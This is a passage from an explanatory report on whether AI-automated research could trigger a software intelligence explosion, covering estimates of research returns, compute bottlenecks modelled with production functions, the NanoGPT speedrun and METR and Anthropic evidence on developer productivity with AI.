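Eth and Davidson estimated $r$ for algorithms in general by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an $r$ of 4. Comparing doubling times is more exact and gives about 3.6, since efficiency doubled every 2.8 years and the workforce every 10.2 years. Forethought warns readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

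The 1.4 that Davidson and Houlden adjusted came from Epoch AI's more careful analysis of image recognition, which gave a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson reached their range of 1 to 4 by raising such figures in a similar way, multiplying them by up to two for improvements after pretraining and by up to two again for new capabilities.

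The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. A beginner and a leading scientist each count as one, and ideas from other fields are missed. Transformers, for example, use shortcuts between layers that researchers developed for image recognition, and a count of language researchers leaves those people out. If their number grew more slowly than the number of language researchers, total effort did too, and the true $r$ is higher than the estimate.

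Research compute is harder to account for, because it grew along with the workforce. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and quadruples its research compute in a year, and its software becomes three times as efficient, which is about 1.6 doublings. Dividing by the growth in staff alone gives an $r$ of 1.6. If staff and compute matter equally, research effort grew by one and a half doublings, and $r$ is about 1.06. If the company then stops adding chips, each doubling of staff adds only half a doubling of research effort, and $r$ falls to 0.53. The same year's data are therefore consistent with a loop that speeds up or one that fades, depending on how much of the progress came from the chips.

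Estimates of progress also depend on the scale of training, which adds to this problem. At a training budget of $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, instead of 3,360-fold. That is 4.3 doublings rather than 11.7, so for the same growth in researchers, $r$ would be little more than a third as large. Replacing an estimate of 3-fold progress a year with Ho's 10-fold would instead roughly double $r$.

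Ho concluded that this evidence made a software explosion less likely, though still possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* replies that scale dependence can support arguments for or against an explosion. If past gains needed ever larger training runs, progress should slow once computing power stops growing. But a developer that already has enormous computing power could benefit at once from a new algorithm that works best at that scale. Better data might also bring large gains without larger training runs.

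The growth equation is another weak point, because Jones developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold. Ho therefore wants more experiments, such as repeating the tests of individual algorithms on larger models and observing how progress changes when researchers have less computing power.

Only a few companies could afford such an experiment at the scale of the largest training runs, and interpreting the results would still require a model. Some critics would rather study what stops AI from doing researchers' actual tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning on the job. Eth and Davidson suggested that companies measure their own software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders, who would then not have to guess at that progress from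 published models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open online contest, offers an unusually complete history of progress on a very small problem. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. They use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. They can change the model's structure and the training procedure, but not the data.

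The NanoGPT speedrun started in 2024 with Karpathy's program, which took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months. By March 2026 the record was 1 minute and 26 seconds, 31 times as fast as Karpathy's program. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors.

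That is more than a sixfold gain each year, measured from the start of the contest. But Karpathy's program was modelled on GPT-2, from 2019, so contestants could start by adding improvements that others had discovered since then. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic; better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold.

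A rate of 1.6-fold is at the low end of published estimates, as expected from a contest that rules out better data and larger models. Adding a rough allowance for improvements in data since GPT-2 raises it to about 2.2-fold. The contest also leaves out everything after pretraining, and some winning tricks may work only on small models. Contestants' methods produced similar but slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. METR warns that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters is probably very different.

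The speedrun also gives AI agents a research task with a clear score. In one branch of the contest, participants mainly change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and try to reach the target in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this task by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The two agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time to achieve this 2% improvement. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a comparison of 18 models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps. Agents can make progress when each attempt takes little compute and is easy to score, but nobody could try 10,000 versions of a training run that takes months.

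### The acceleration of 2024

Capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Epoch AI looked at the models that set a new record on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when released. Among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, it rose by about 14 points a year.

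Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the apparent acceleration was more than chance by comparing how well eight curves predict results that came after the data used to fit them. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML programming tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained them to work that way. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

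The exact timing of the acceleration is less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an automatic search for a change in trend dates it to April 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out, and finds that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Automated AI research is unlikely to have caused this jump in the pace of progress. As late as March 2025, Forethought wrote that AI systems struggled with longer and less well-defined research tasks. The new reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning are a simpler explanation. Human researchers can therefore more than double the pace of progress on a measure like the ECI by finding a better way to train models, so a similar jump in later years would not by itself show that AI caused it.

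The ECI record rose in roughly a straight line until June 2026, even as AI took on more of the research. This is weak evidence against a strong feedback loop in this period, because several upward-bending curves fit the data almost as well and the index covers only released models.

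## Whether scarce computing power holds researchers back

Automating AI research could give a developer the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers, but they would all have to test their ideas on the chips the developer already has. Running these automated researchers would also take up some of those chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

Experiments already take up most of the computing power used for research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. No developer has published how much it spends on running AI systems as researchers.

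### Two production functions

How far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how the two combine, which economists describe with a production function. The simplest one here is the Cobb-Douglas function, the mixture of labour and research compute that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation:

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$), a hundred times the labour on the same chips gives ten times the research effort. Each further hundredfold increase in labour gives another tenfold increase in effort, without limit.

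The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function can also describe inputs that replace each other more easily, or less easily, than that:

$$R = \left(\alpha L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. At 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, the scarcer input caps research effort, however much there is of the other.

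The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour grows and compute stays the same, with labour and compute weighted equally. It leaves out losses from people duplicating each other's work.

| Increase in labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | $\sigma = 0.9$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.5 | 17 | 32 |
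| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 5.0 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | 512 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.7, a million times as many researchers with the same computing power would make research only five times as fast. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated this value for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI has argued that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out at an elasticity that low. Davidson responds in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in April 2025.

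Small differences in $\sigma$ have a very large effect once labour has grown a thousandfold, but almost none when it has grown tenfold. AI has made staff at today's companies perhaps a few times as productive, so evidence from those companies is little help in working out which column applies.

### From faster staff to faster progress

For increases of the size seen so far, a Cobb-Douglas function may be good enough. Ryan Greenblatt used one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model, without explaining exactly what the figure meant. Greenblatt asked what would follow if it were a serial labour acceleration, meaning that staff with AI achieve as much as they would without it if they all worked four times faster.

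Greenblatt's formula for the speed of algorithmic progress is

$$\text{speed} = (\text{serial labour acceleration})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

with both inputs measured relative to their starting levels. The exponents add up to 1, so staff who worked four times as fast with four times the research compute would make progress four times as fast. If compute doesn't change, a fourfold acceleration gives $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15.

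Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to the growth of training compute, which faster staff don't affect:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

Greenblatt considers other exponents plausible. With 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on compute, algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast and AI overall 2.1 times as fast. With 0.3 on labour and 0.7 on compute, the figures drop to 1.5 and 1.3. To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast in the first case and 21 times as fast in the second, compared with 5.3 times under Greenblatt's preferred exponents. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If that means a 40-fold acceleration, the formula implies an exponent on labour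 of about 0.25.

Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. A company that divides its budget efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. That favours a labour exponent nearer 0.3 than 0.55, although the estimate covers the whole cost of models, not just research.

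The formula describes the immediate speed-up, before improvements become harder to find. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

### What fixed compute does to the loop

Giving compute a weight in research effort also makes it harder for the software loop to accelerate. Suppose $r$ is measured per doubling of labour and research compute together. If AI doubles the labour while the chips stay the same, a labour weight of 0.55 means research effort grows by only 0.55 of a doubling. The loop then accelerates only if $0.55\,r$ is above 1, so $r$ must exceed about 1.8. The threshold is 1.4 with a labour weight of 0.7, and 3.3 with a weight of 0.3.

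Chan and colleagues ignored compute limits when they calculated a tenfold acceleration from values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Those values come from counts of published authors. If author counts are a fair proxy for all research effort, only the top of that range exceeds the threshold of 1.8.

The CES function gives a stricter condition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with $\sigma$ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, software progress can accelerate without end only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. If ideas don't get easier to find, the acceleration eventually stops, but it can still be very large. With $\sigma$ at 0.9, research could become hundreds of times as fast before reaching the ceiling.

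Forethought answered the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In the Cobb-Douglas version, this can remove the problem completely. If doubling software efficiency both doubles the number of automated researchers and halves the compute needed for every experiment, then labour and effective research compute double together. Research effort therefore doubles too, and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1.

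Better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments on the same hardware only if those experiments stay the same size. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But it will probably use the gain to put twice as much effective compute into its next model. If researchers can learn what works for that model only from experiments nearly as large, each experiment needs as much physical compute as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore suggest counting the near-frontier experiments a company can run, by dividing its research compute by the compute in its largest training run. Better algorithms make both more effective by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change.

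The truth could lie between these cases. If a hundredfold increase in the largest model's effective compute required experiments only ten times as large, half of the efficiency gain, counted in doublings, would go towards running more experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, the threshold for $r$ would then be about 1.3.

Researchers don't know how large their experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already make useful predictions from very small models, but may learn little from them about what works at ever larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured efficiency gain depended on scale, which is a reason for caution about relying on small experiments. A small experiment in 2017 would have shown only a fraction of the transformer's eventual advantage.

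### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to work out $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that minimises its costs should use more of it per researcher. How much more depends on $\sigma$:

$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Here $w$ is pay and $p$ is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company with $\sigma = 0.7$ uses five times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of the research budget falls. With $\sigma = 2$, the company uses a hundred times as much, and compute's share rises.

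Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and based compute prices on the cost of renting chips. For pay, they used financial statements where these existed, and otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

The simple version of the equation gave $\sigma = 2.58$, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour replaces compute so easily that fixed compute would not stop an explosion. The version with near-frontier experiments gave $-0.10$, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

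The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if compute could easily replace labour. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay, because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies kept buying these experiments as the price rose, so they probably can't do without them.

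Whitfill and Wu warn that neither result is secure. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. The estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 cited above suggests that research used closer to nine times as much as training. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect $\sigma$ if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed could distort both results. The assumption of a constant ratio matters more in the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Once the equation controls for training compute, the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices.

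Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they looked only at DeepMind, which had the best pay data, and when they left out 2024, when AI might already have been helping with research. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is low enough to put a ceiling on progress, although a high one.

More than a year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others. The paper calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive and proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving staff. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues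 also concluded in September 2026 that the evidence was mixed.

### How well Davidson's counterarguments hold up

Davidson doubts that an elasticity from manufacturing applies to AI research. A factory worker can do little to replace a missing machine, whereas a researcher with more time can choose experiments more carefully or try an idea on a smaller model first. This is a good reason not to rely on the 0.7 figure, but it doesn't give us a better estimate.

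The history of computing is a stronger argument against a low ceiling. In the 13 years after AlexNet, by rough estimates, the compute available for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while research labour grew only a few thousandfold. If both mattered equally at the start and $\sigma$ was 0.7, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling research compute would speed up research by less than 1%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips for experiments, yet they spend enormous sums on them. Davidson takes this as evidence that the elasticity between labour and raw computing power is above about 0.83, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher.

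The same argument is much weaker against the claim that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown a hundred-million-fold. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so near-frontier experiments should have become scarcer. If they were essential, algorithmic progress would have slowed. But the leading companies also increased their own computing budgets very quickly and may have kept the number of large experiments roughly constant, which Davidson can't confidently rule out. Without the companies' internal records, the history of algorithmic progress can't show whether near-frontier experiments are essential.

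Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so ten times more or faster researchers should bring a large gain. But a CES function with a low elasticity, which puts a ceiling on the gain from extra labour, also predicts the slowdown. With $\sigma = 0.7$ and equal weights, a tenth of the labour makes research about four times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times as fast.

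Davidson's argument from the growth of computing power therefore makes a fivefold ceiling on raw compute unlikely. The need for near-frontier experiments could still hold researchers back, unless AI systems become better than people at learning from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a researcher who can get the same information from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A constant level of this skill doesn't change whether the loop accelerates, but if the skill improves along with the software, fixed compute becomes less of a constraint with every generation.

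### Experiments and training runs take time

More chips would let a developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment would still take time. Some of the computations in training can't start until earlier ones finish, and a full training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

Epoch AI found that the time spent training the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can't go on indefinitely. A very long run uses methods and chips that are out of date by the time it finishes, so a competitor who starts later can overtake it. The paper put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the figure to about 9 months, and expected the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

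In a simple model, the best length for a training run is $1/g$, where $g$ is the continuous growth rate of the effective compute a developer can get from each day of training. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the work chips do per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these give $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.4$ a year, and a best length of 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

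Shortening training runs uses up some of the gains in software efficiency. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson roughly estimated that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For new models to arrive twice as often, the developer must also halve training time, which takes one more doubling. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

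This assumes that training times have been falling gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which a system that can do all AI research appears after a 100-day training run. In one version, progress runs away after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first run takes only 30 days, the 16 months falls to 10. The calculation leaves out improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better tools, further training of an existing model, or software that runs the same model more cheaply. These could make the acceleration faster.

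Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that time limits the loop in which AI systems help build better ones, even when each improvement is very large. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one system to the next. In standard growth models, improvements feed back continuously, so progress can reach infinity in a finite time. In Ord's model, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Ord expects progress to speed up while people and machines shorten the loop, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate. If a generation could never take less than a month and each one doubled the efficiency of software, efficiency would grow at most 4,096-fold a year.

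Adding researchers may not shorten the loop much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that researchers working at the same time have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from each other's results, and that their tools limit how many can do this usefully. Standard models omit this limit, so research in them can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. An explosion could still happen if the tools improved as fast as the number of automated researchers grew. If they improved much more slowly, AI would still speed up progress, but the pace might not keep rising. Trammell suggests testing this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as improving the training of NanoGPT, and finding when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

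## What experiments, work records and staff surveys show about research productivity

To turn these formulas into predictions, researchers need to know how much AI helps the people who use it. They have run controlled trials, studied work records and surveyed staff. Estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 range from almost no gain to a thirteenfold gain, partly because people use "productivity" to mean different things.

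### Trials with software developers

The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on the mature projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

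Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed they had saved 20%. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and few people know their code as well as these developers did. But the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because so much of the later evidence consists of people's judgements of their own speed.

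METR, which had run this trial, began a larger one in August 2025. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but could take two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept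 the restriction.

Some developers abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and switched between tasks while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each one had taken.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models do speed developers up materially. That conclusion depends more on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR than on the measured times. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, arrived at a 20% speed-up by assuming large gains for the people and tasks missing from the data. It uses those assumptions to explore how much the bias could matter, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

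METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each participant to work either always or never with AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. The difficulty grows as AI improves, because people lose more by working without it.

### What coding transcripts measure

Transcripts let researchers study people's ordinary work without taking AI away from anyone, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

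One language model shortened the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced software engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful work. Failed attempts and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. METR then divided this estimate by the time the staff member actually spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was using several agents.

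The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well have helped. METR's trials had developers finish one task at a time, so their results could have left out any such gain.

METR treats the results as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. The transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code, including meetings. The staff were also specialists in their own work, so they would often have been faster than the imagined engineer. If someone spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, the count of active time misses that half hour, which makes the savings look larger.

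METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of these, and were more often too high than too low. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, all of their answers were below the figures from the transcripts. One might have expected the reverse, because developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

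The biggest problem is that people do extra work when AI makes it faster. METR looked at eight pieces of one staff member's finished work and found that the person would not have done about half of them without AI. An Anthropic staff survey found that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Such work may be useful, but it wasn't worth the time it would have taken without AI.

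### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Researchers often call the productivity gain from AI "uplift". METR (2026) distinguishes three ways of measuring it. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more useful work they get done after rearranging their time to make the most of AI.

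Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day coding and four writing documents, and AI makes the coding four times as fast but doesn't help with the documents. The engineer could now finish the old day's work in five hours, an uplift of 1.6. If the engineer instead keeps spending four hours on each, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI (16 of coding and four of writing), so the uplift on new tasks is 2.5.

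The uplift in value depends on how useful the extra code is. METR's example assumes that value is the square root of the amount of code times the number of documents. Four times the code with the same number of documents is then worth twice as much. For a coding speed-up of $g$, the three measures are

$$\frac{2}{1+1/g} \;\le\; \sqrt{g} \;\le\; \frac{1+g}{2}$$

The gap widens quickly as coding gets faster.

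| Coding speed-up | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5-fold | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | 1.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

This order holds if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how people value their output, and that METR's economists replied that the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. The order could still fail to hold if workers misjudge how much AI helps, or code more because coding has become fun.

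METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it take so little effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's API. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. All four years would count towards uplift on new tasks, even though nobody would have spent that long on the job.

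### Asking staff

When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. The average was 152%, or about 2.5 times as productive. For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about 4 times. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, so the increase from 2.5 to 4 may understate how much people's answers changed. The two groups of staff also differed.

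Anthropic later gave more detail about the Mythos poll, in which 130 people from its research teams estimated in March 2026 how much more they produced with the model than they would have without AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. The median answer was again about 4 times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

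Anthropic's staff were much less impressed when the company asked them whether Mythos Preview could replace a person. Only one of 18 thought it could already take over from an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Staff said its weaknesses included judgement, checking its own work and handling vague, week-long tasks. In the first weeks of use, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it.

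In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the earlier, 16-person survey. METR mainly objected to the question of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer.

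Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use their answers to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people gave answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they meant. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic's original summary had counted this person as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this conclusion on other evidence.

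The 2.5-fold productivity estimate came from a different question, so most of these faults don't affect it. But it still comes from a small sample, and METR doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work. The Mythos poll was about eight times as large, but a larger sample can't correct an error that most people share. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same proportional error, the fourfold gain they reported would really be about 2.7-fold. They have much more experience with AI than the developers in the trial had, so their error could well be smaller.

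Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Greenblatt estimated a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55 for Anthropic, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt called the 1.55 a low-confidence guess, and it is not based on any measurement.

The gap between 1.55 and 4 may partly reflect different definitions. Greenblatt points out that "4x productivity" need not mean a fourfold serial labour acceleration. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff. Quadrupling the staff would help less than making everyone four times as fast, because more people would have to coordinate. To reduce the confusion, Greenblatt would rather survey people who understand these definitions well than a representative sample of employees.

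Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and doctoral students. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, such as how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers implied a gain of between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. When asked the same question about three dates, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

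The survey supports METR's distinction between speed and value, but respondents may not have understood the questions as METR intended. One question asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. METR expected larger answers to this question than to the one about months, because several people lose time coordinating, but the answers were not clearly larger.

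METR also examined the claims of the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see some of the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It found two other claims suspicious and one partly convincing, and had too little information to judge the last two. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they answered more cautiously because they knew about the 2025 trial, though their work may also differ. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

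### Eight times the code

Anthropic also has code records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might mean for research. Researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues, and eight times the code doesn't give them eight times as many good ideas to test. Kwa began with a Cobb-Douglas function, this time combining code with everything else a researcher does. If AI speeds up only the coding, the uplift is

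$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is 2.83.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what other people found reasonable, but the result depends heavily on this choice. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the same formula gives 1.9, and 4.3 at 70%.

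The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time coding. Kwa therefore also tried CES functions, which allow that share to change. Code and other work might be complements, so extra code is of little use without more thinking. Or they might be substitutes, so a researcher can test ten ideas instead of working out which one is best.

| Code and other work | $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up | Time spent coding | Uplift |
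|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift is almost the same whether code and other work are assumed to be complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers use the time they save for other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code in the little time they still spend on it. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of less than five times is enough. The two estimates are this close partly by luck, because they agree best when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold growth used here.

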